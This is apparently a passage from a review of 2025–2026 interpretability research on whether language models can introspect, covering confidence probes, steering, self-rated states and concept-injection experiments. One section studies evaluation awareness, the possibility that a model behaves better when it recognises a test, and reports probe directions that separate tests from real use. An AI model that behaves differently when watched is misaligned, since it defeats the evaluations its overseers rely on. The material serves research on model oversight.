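Another feature from the same work shows how a direction can track a model's ignorance without being about the model. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. (AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences about a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a patient whose condition nobody had disclosed. It may represent that something is unknown, regardless of who doesn't know it.

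### A direction for correct answers

In *The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues studied the geometry of a related signal in 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They showed each model questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, each paired with a right or wrong answer, and trained probes to tell whether the answer was right. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. The researchers use "confidence" to mean this decodable correctness, not anything the model says.

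They then limited the probes to the few dimensions most closely related to the labels. For every model, the probes did best with two to eight dimensions and worse with more. For GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra dimensions mostly added noise.

This may sound like a code spread over several directions, but the simplest rule that works in this small space uses only one. The rule calls an answer correct if its activation x is closer to the average for correct answers, μ_c, than to the average for incorrect ones, μ_i. Squaring both distances and cancelling the common term gives

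‖x − μ_c‖² < ‖x − μ_i‖² ⟺ 2x·(μ_c − μ_i) > ‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_i‖²

The right-hand side of the second inequality is constant, so the rule compares the projection of x onto μ_c − μ_i with a threshold. The other dimensions help estimate this direction. Even a probe with a single dimension had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.07 below the best in every model.

To test the direction's causal effect, Cho and colleagues added it at every token while Qwen2-7B answered 617 new questions. The error rate was 0.61 with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 0.52 with the strongest push towards "correct". They report this as a 9.1-point effect, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for an orthogonal one. The two controls are nearly the same test, because the orthogonal vector is a random vector minus its tiny component along the learned direction. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

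The steering experiment measured the models' accuracy, not their own reports of it. Cho and colleagues also compared their probes with a form of self-report called P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 in four models, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. But on three ordinary benchmarks, P(True) in Qwen2-7B reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as the internal measure.

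Cho and colleagues explain the gap on TruthfulQA by saying that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects what it believes. But if the model believes the misconception, the probe can't be detecting doubt. It may instead have learned to recognize the kind of claim that people often get wrong. This fits the poor transfer of probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models, so there may also be a more general signal.

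### Deciding whether to answer

A model that uses its confidence should decline to answer when that confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from the answer probabilities, predicted when it would abstain in the second much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its earlier confidence was 77%. Because GPT-4o couldn't abstain in the first round, a general reluctance to answer couldn't have influenced the confidence measure.

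To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This result is hard to interpret because of how Kumaran and colleagues built their vector. They took the difference between second-round trials where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and those where it preferred answering only weakly. That vector should contain a tendency to answer, whether or not confidence causes that tendency. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, but the model picks the most probable option, so this movement is almost the same thing as deciding to answer. They chose the second round so that the vector would match the setting in which they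 used it. A vector from the first round, where the model couldn't abstain, would be a stricter test.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a model could work out a rating at that moment, or it could look up an evaluation it made as soon as the answer was complete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tests these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the request for a rating could not affect the model's computation at the line break.

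Steering at the line break still changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect, although a probe could decode confidence there too.

Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's activation between questions to test whether it holds only the content of the answer, which would change the rating indirectly. A high-confidence question received a lower rating when the activation came from a low-confidence question, although its text stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question changed the rating much less.

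They also blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20% of ratings changed, mostly because of layers 22 to 28. When the final colon could not attend to the line break, about 21% changed, mostly because of layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The information therefore travels from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Most ratings stayed the same under each block, so the information probably takes other routes as well.

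The activation at the line break holds more than a summary of how probable the answer was. It explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10%. It also holds information that the stated confidence leaves out. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that activations at this token help to predict whether a model will notice its own error, even after accounting for its stated confidence. These activations also help to predict which errors the model can correct.

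Both papers call this second-order confidence, a term from neuroscience for an evaluation that is separate from the signals behind the original decision. The strongest evidence comes from the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first word. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the rating. But the result also suggests that the model evaluates the finished answer, not the process that produced it. It might grade someone else's answer the same way, which would fall short of the second-order process that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

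### Stated confidence and accuracy can come apart

A model's confidence rating can depend on an internal signal and still be wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of inaccurate confidence ratings in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded how often the model was right. In a Qwen model, a linear probe on activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence predicted this rate with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. The two probes' weight vectors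 were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information for an accurate rating but fails to use it.

The overconfident ratings are better evidence than the orthogonal probes that something goes wrong between the internal signal and the report. Probes can be orthogonal even when their readings nearly always agree. This happens, for example, with the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) if activations have two numbers that usually rise and fall together. The cosine between probes also depends on the method. It reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar compared differences between average activations instead of probe weights, and fell to −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response.

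The direction for stated confidence has a clear causal effect on the confidence a model reports. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. Adding the vector raised this to 86%, and subtracting it lowered it to 18%. The model was rating its confidence without solving the problems, so its ability had not changed. A vector built from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia and general knowledge. This is one of the most direct links between a linear direction and a self-report, but the direction controls the reported number whether or not that number is accurate.

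### Six states at once

If a model has directions for confidence and recognition, it might also have them for other aspects of its situation. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues trained probes for six: awareness of evaluation, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and "intentionality", which here means answering strictly rather than exploring the topic. For each, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but opposite framings. For capability, one prompt described the model as a mathematical expert and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes.

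The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer, where chance is 0.50.

| Model | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rises with size among the Qwen models. The last two rows are less certain because all the accuracies for these models are multiples of one seventh, which suggests the test sets had very few items.

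The larger problem is that each prompt states the property in words, so a probe may only be detecting the wording. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for effort was already perfect after the first layer, when the model had done little beyond reading the words. The probes also worked on new factual questions, with an average accuracy of about 80% in the Qwen models, but those questions included the same framing sentences. The six probe directions were nearly orthogonal (largest cosine 0.25, average below 0.06). This shows that the model distinguishes the six framings, which it could do without having six internal states to monitor.

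Steering gave mixed results. Qwen3-14B solved four of only 16 mathematics problems when Li and colleagues subtracted the capability direction, six without steering, and seven when they added it. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction slightly lowered accuracy. Steering with the effort direction had a clearer effect in that model, cutting the average response from 680 words to 491. Steering with the direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect in the three models of up to 30 billion parameters, although probes decoded that expertise well in two of them.

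The researchers also added all six directions together and measured the matching behaviours. Five of the six behaviours changed as predicted in Qwen3-30B, but only 16 of 30 did across all five models, about what chance would give. The researchers didn't ask the models to describe their own states in any of these tests, so even the stronger effects show only that the directions can control behaviour, not that the models have self-knowledge.

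### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) compared what six open models represent about being tested with what they say about it in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They computed a direction in each model by averaging the activation differences across 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presented as coming from a real user and the other from an AI evaluator. Projections onto this direction separated new benchmark prompts from real conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

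To measure what the models said, the researchers collected their responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Across prompts, the rank correlation between these scores and the projections stayed below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions correlated more strongly with the scores.

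A low correlation was partly unavoidable, because the models so rarely mentioned being tested. If a share p of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, even a direction that ranks every response perfectly has a rank correlation of only

ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p))

The highest possible rank correlation is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, which showed awareness of testing most often (in 6.1% of responses), and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, which showed it in 0.17%. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so tests were compared only with other tests. The direction is clearly a poor guide to when these models mention a test, but the figure of 0.19 exaggerates the gap between representing a test and talking about it.

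Steering towards "evaluation" changed what the models said, raising the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and the model often returned an empty response. Since the direction came from prompts that mentioned an evaluator, adding it may make a model bring up the subject without making its statements more accurate. Every prompt here really was a test, so any remark about testing was correct. Steering during ordinary conversations would show whether the models also claim to be in a test when they are not.

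Olmo's developers published models from several stages of training, which let Heidari and colleagues see when the direction appears. The base models already separated tests from conversations, though less well than later versions. Supervised finetuning on example responses changed the direction considerably. Its cosine similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Later training hardly changed it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between stages.

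Finetuning also raised the share of responses that showed awareness, from 0.5% to 3.7% for the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% for the larger. It may have connected an existing distinction inside the models to their responses, but the two could also have changed independently.

### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

Developers sometimes ask models to rate their own wellbeing, but these ratings are useful only if they reflect a state that existed before the question. In *Don't Ask* (March 2026), Martorell and Bianchi tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from responses the models wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. After each turn, they asked the model to rate one state from 0 to 9, and left the question out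 of the rest of the conversation.

The researchers validated the probes without using any ratings. Steering along each direction made the models' responses express the corresponding state more strongly, according to another model that judged pairs of responses. Probe scores also rose when they told a model to express a state and then removed the instruction.

The ratings hardly tracked the probe scores taken before the question. Over ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the ratings for all three rose. Within a turn, a probe score one standard deviation higher corresponded to a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the token from which the model produces its rating, this range was 0.09 to 0.33.

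The choice of token alone did not explain the difference, because the association was again close to zero at the same position after the user's real next message. The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. A shift of the same size in every conversation would not weaken the association, but the question also changed which conversations scored higher than others. Probe scores at the start of consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50, while the correlation between the score after the rating question and the score after the real next message was only 0.12.

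Steering along a state's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the models seem to use these directions. But each rating doesn't depend specifically on the direction for its own state. A rating was most strongly associated with the matching probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not match the right probe more closely.

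Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the models' ratings carry some information about affective directions, mostly as measured after the question, and that nobody should use them to measure the state before it. Even this may overstate how informative the ratings are, because the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the number. A probe for happiness may therefore partly detect that the model is about to give a high number. As with the finetuned models' ratings of risk, a reversed scale would help to separate happiness from high numbers. Models can learn to predict some of their own activations from examples in the prompt, as a later section explains, but these models had no such examples.

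### Does a linear code for a state amount to knowledge of it?

Representing a property linearly isn't enough for a model to know it has that property. A direction that makes a model write cheerfully may only dispose it to write that way, like the vectors for risk. Awareness of testing is a kind of knowledge, but mainly about the prompt, which an outside observer can also read.

Recognition of names and confidence in an answer come closer to introspection, because they concern what the model itself knows. Both affect behaviour, and both can change a self-report. For confidence, researchers have traced how the model gets from its answer to its rating. When the rating is accurate, this satisfies the lightweight definition of introspection, but it doesn't show that the model examines how it reached the answer. To test for this, an experimenter could change how the model produces an answer while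 keeping the words the same, for instance by making it guess correctly where it would normally recall. If the rating then changed, the model would be using information that isn't in the finished answer. Presenting the model's answer as someone else's would show whether the evaluation is specific to its own answers.

The linear account is right that one vector at one token can raise or lower a stated confidence, but the rating also depends on several steps at different tokens and layers, which supports the distributed account. The evidence also shows that a model can contain an accurate signal and still describe itself inaccurately. Miao and Ungar reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven by reading a model's likely accuracy with one probe and then steering its stated confidence to match, so the researchers' probe, rather than the model itself, connected the state to the report.

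## Can models notice a concept planted in their activations?

Researchers who ask a model how confident or cheerful it is can only estimate the right answer, usually with a probe. With concept injection, they know the right answer because they chose which concept to plant in the model's activations. Lindsey used this method on nine of Anthropic's Claude models in October 2025.

### One trial, step by step

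To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at the last token before the answer. Lindsey then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words, which leaves whatever is particular to bread. If activations had three numbers, (4, 1, 2) for bread and (1, 1, 3) on average, the vector would be (3, 0, −1). Injecting it at strength 2 would add (6, 0, −2).

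The model then reads a message from a researcher who claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into its network and says half the trials will be controls. The model briefly acknowledges this, and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break before this question and continues at every token of the model's answer.

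Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answer. To succeed, the tested model must answer coherently, name the right concept, and claim a detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers that the model could have inferred by reading its own text. In one such case, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", noticed the strange word and changed its answer.

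Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network. This is the rate at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey tried, so it is lower at typical settings. The other models did worse. The production models produced no false detections in 100 control trials. All nine models tested predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% rate may be a poor guide to how the Claude models of 2026 perform.

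The models usually did not detect injections that were too weak. If an injection was too strong, the concept dominated the answer, and a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Other failures fell between these two, as when a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

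The model also needed the explanation at the start. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. This resembles the test with opposite directions, in which a one-sided linear detector can respond to v or −v but not both. But averages over many concepts can't show whether both directions worked for the same concept.

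Lindsey found related abilities in two other experiments. In the first, the models could copy a sentence and also name a concept injected over its tokens, both more often than chance. In the second, Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended, so its answer depended on earlier activations as well as the text. This second ability was most sensitive to injections at an earlier layer than the others, which suggests a separate mechanism.

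### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, November 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, which is that steering confuses the models. When Godet steered Mistral 22B and several smaller models while asking them yes-or-no questions, they began to say that they detected an injected thought, but also to agree that 1 + 1 = 3.

Godet subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". The model computes the probability of each answer from these scores. As the injection grew stronger, the difference rose in the same way for both questions. Godet attributes this to steering confusing the model. A confused model has no strong preference between the answers, so a difference that starts far below zero moves up towards zero.

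Lindsey checked for a bias toward "yes" by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a bias that is too small to change the answer. Suppose the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" starts at −4 for the question about injection and at −8 for an unrelated arithmetic question, and steering adds 5 to both. The model now says "yes" to the first question (+1) but still says "no" to the second (−3).

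In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they injected concepts at the first layer and the highest strength, the model appeared to detect the injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the injections raised the gap by almost the same amount on the detection question (3.19) as on factual questions with the answer "no" (3.22). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

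*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on LessWrong, extended the comparison to 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions (a difference of 0.013, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16). How far an answer moved depended mostly on where it started, and in several models the answers to questions with an obvious "yes" answer, such as "Is the Earth round?", moved towards "no". The post concludes that injection weakens strong preferences in either direction.

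The average combines very different results from individual models. The difference was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion, so something other than a uniform loss of confidence must be affecting some models. But a positive difference doesn't prove detection, because the value for a question can shrink more if it starts further from zero.

### Finding the altered sentence

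Asking a question that can't be answered "yes" or "no" avoids the problem. In *Introspection via localization* (2025), Godet showed models five numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one of them, and had the model complete a statement identifying that sentence. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Models with about a billion parameters did better than that, and Gemma 3 27B reached 98% accuracy at its best layer. Godet had not expected this to work in such small models, and now suspects that they can detect injections but don't report them.

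Hahami and colleagues got similar results from the same Llama model that had failed their yes-or-no test. It identified the altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy, and the sentence with the stronger injection out of two with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers.

A model may pick the injected sentence because it stands out, without recognizing that anything was injected. Godet checked this by asking the model which sentence it preferred, and it picked the injected one only about as often as chance. But when a commenter asked Qwen 2.5 14B about abstractness, it picked the injected sentence at least as often as when asked about injection. Godet had built the vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract.

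Zou and colleagues included the option "none" in their version with ten marked tokens. The models found the right token in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text at that position instead of injecting the concept, so the models weren't just picking the most unusual word. They were less reliable at answering "none" when nothing had been injected. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 13% of these clean trials.

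A linear probe can locate the altered sentence before the model learns to report it, which matters for interpreting success at this task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a probe to read the sentence's position from activations at the last token of the prompt. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released checkpoints from many stages of training. The test used nine sentences and a strong injection at the first layer. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model itself was at chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels.

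An injection leaves a trace of its position that a linear probe can find, and attention spreads this trace even before the model has learned anything about injections. Training then teaches the model to use a trace of this kind. Rubin and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on the same features as the probe, but a model that does well on this task may still have little access to the rest of its processing.

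### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Lindsey's original question on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, and measured detection separately from identification. The table gives the range across injection layers, as a share of coherent answers.

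| | Claims a detection | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) |

Neither model produced a false alarm in the control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these trials and Llama had 50. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

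Lederman and Mahowald also tested for a yes-bias with questions much closer to the original than arithmetic. While steering Qwen, they showed it a conversation and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Its reports of detecting an injection at those layers are therefore weak evidence that it noticed one.

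Where this bias was weaker, the models still accepted some strange claims. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted either claim, so a general willingness to say "yes" could account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

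#### Apples

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its wrong guess was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word. When prompted only to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it 0.01%, so Llama's "apple" answers remain unexplained.

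Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect a disturbance without getting any information about its content, and then guess. If the signal did carry content, wrong guesses should resemble the right answer, as "cake" resembles "bread". Their scoring weakens this argument a little, because they told the grader to accept any answer close in meaning to the right one, so a near miss like "cake" would have been counted as correct. Even so, correct answers were rare.

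#### Separating detection from naming

Three further experiments tried to change one ability without changing the other.

In the first experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This increased how often Qwen named the concept correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35) and how often it detected an injection by up to 11.4 points. The word alone never led to a false detection. The hint therefore helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice an injection.

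They next stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen answered. Detection hardly changed. Mentions of the concept became much rarer for injections at layers 50 to 90, which suggests that the vector had been putting the word into the answer. But mentions did not fall significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, so some information about the concept apparently survives there without continued steering. Those layers include the ones where Lederman and Mahowald most trust the reports of detection.

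Qwen's claim to have detected something was often clear from its first token, but it named a concept only later. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct names took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for layer 35. If Qwen had already identified the concept when it detected the injection, there would be no obvious reason for correct names to take longer. The delay makes more sense if steering gradually overcomes the model's tendency to say "apple".

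Lederman and Mahowald compare this with an influential theory of introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people explain their own behaviour by making up plausible causes. If models detect only that something is odd, they may also be unable to tell altered activations from an altered prompt. Singh and colleagues tested whether models can do this, and a later section discusses their work.

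In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald reported that at some layers there were many detections when Qwen was asked about itself and few when it was asked about another model. They took this gap as evidence that Qwen has "direct access" to its own state, but have since withdrawn that reading. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and detections also dropped when they used equally long prompts about Qwen itself. When they shortened the prompt about another model, Qwen answered "yes" far more often, though in many cases still less often than with the original prompt about itself, so some of the gap may be real.

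### A signal that fades before the answer

If the injected vector is still active while the model answers, it can directly make the model name the concept. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. The post tested whether models knew which concept had been injected. For example, after injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", it asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

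A researcher from a different experiment replied that the post had left the steering on throughout, which adds noise and makes it impossible to rule out leakage. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processes the first part of the conversation, then remove it before asking the question. A transformer stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read (the keys and values that attention uses) and draws on them when it reads later ones. The text is the same with or without an injection, so the model can detect the injection only from these stored results.

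Early results showed almost no effect. In *qwen introspection*, a blog post from December 2025, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. In the fuller experiment with nine concepts, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

The researchers then added to the prompt an explanation of how a transformer can use its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose to only 0.8%. Text of the same length about gardening, or about introspection in human psychology, helped much less.

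The signal was stronger inside the network than in the answer. Applying the model's final projection to each layer showed a preference for "yes" from about layer 48 of 64. The gap between injected and clean runs was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100%, but the gap mostly disappeared in the last two or three layers. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when their larger models answered "no", middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than in control runs.

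Developers may have trained the models to deny having unusual abilities, or the models may have learned from ordinary text that such claims are unlikely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list both possibilities without testing them. Either way, if a model tends to say "no", counting its answers can underestimate what its activations contain.

#### How much content is there?

To test whether the model could identify the injected concept, the researchers asked it to choose from a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection". They shuffled the list between trials. The answer was a number and the steering was off, so a tendency to say "bread" couldn't produce the right answer.

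They measured the result as mutual information,

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

where H is uncertainty in bits. If the model always picked the right concept, I would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If its answers had nothing to do with the injection, I would be zero. The highest value was 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine concepts down to three. With Lindsey's style of question, the explanatory document raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The researchers took these readings at layer 62, before the signal fades.

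The model identified some concepts much better than others. In the 1.05-bit condition, it picked "programming" in 99.7% of cases when that was the injected concept, but also in 43% of cases overall. It picked "truth" in another 32%. It picked "bread" no more often than the background rate when that concept was injected, and "death" less often. "Programming" may be this coding model's default guess, as "apple" is for other models. Still, a model that only guessed its default words, whatever the injected concept, would score zero bits, so the answers must have carried some information about the concept.

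Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can survive without the model noticing the injection. Injecting "programming" could make the stored results slightly more like those of a text about programming, and the model could match them to a concept on the list without detecting that they had been altered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They call their result "concept-specific intervention reporting" and don't claim that the model monitors itself.

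The results suggest that detection and identification share some capacity in this model. Across 24 versions of the prompt, the probability of "yes" after an injection correlated with the mutual information at 0.68. Two larger models showed no significant correlation. With the prompts that gave the most information about content, the model distinguished injected from clean runs no better than chance, which fits better with two separate abilities.

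The results also depended on the prompt in ways that are hard to explain. A vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, placed after a page of meaningless filler text, gave 84% accuracy, compared with 70% for the correct explanation with the document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% because the model then gave false positives in 97% of runs without an injection. It seems more likely that a prompt changes a model's tendency to answer "yes" than that it helps the model detect injections.

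### Which models can do it?

In another attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, none of 400 injected trials met all four conditions. With weak injections the model wrote normally but didn't mention the concept, with strong ones it named the concept in garbled text, and no strength in between worked. One suggested explanation is that Anthropic's training gives Claude the ability to notice injected concepts.

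Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that the failed attempt may have planted concepts at the wrong layers. It used layers 70 to 100, roughly where Lindsey had succeeded in Claude. In the same Llama model, Lederman and Mahowald found detection in 31.7% of coherent answers at layer 30 but only 4.3% at layer 70. The failed attempt also tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps". It compressed the model's weights to eight bits, which might have affected the result. The failure is good evidence that Lindsey's settings don't carry over to another model, but much weaker evidence that the other model lacks the ability.

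*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text, including two from the newer Qwen3.5 family. Given a plain grey image, each model reported what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. The steering vector was active only while the model answered. To measure leakage, the researchers applied the same steering and asked only for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind.

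| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | Says the word without being asked about thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | not measurable |

Gemma is the clear exception. It named the concept in most of the trials where it detected something, almost ten times as often as we would expect from leakage alone, and reported an injection in only 3 of 972 clean trials. The idea that models detect a signal with no content fits Gemma poorly. It fits Qwen3-VL much better, since that model detected most injections but hardly ever identified the concept. All three Qwen models, old and new, named the concept less often than they said the word under steering alone, so leakage could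 explain their correct answers.

But Gemma's success was fragile. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of some other object, detection fell to 15.3% and correct naming to under 3%. When they doubled the injection's strength, the share of trials in which the model listed the concept among the things it *saw* rose from 22.7% to 51%. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures even though nothing had been injected. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

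## Is the detection of an injected concept one direction or a circuit?

Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts far more often than leakage would predict, and researchers have studied detection most closely in this model. In March 2026, Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into it at layer 37 of 62. They ran 100 trials per concept and asked Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. They used a judge model to classify whether each answer claimed a detection.

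Gemma reported detecting an injected concept in 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate ranged from 0% for "silk", "mirrors" and "irony" to 100% for "garlic". It gave no false alarms when the trial number in the prompt was between 1 and 10. Some other numbers caused false alarms, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

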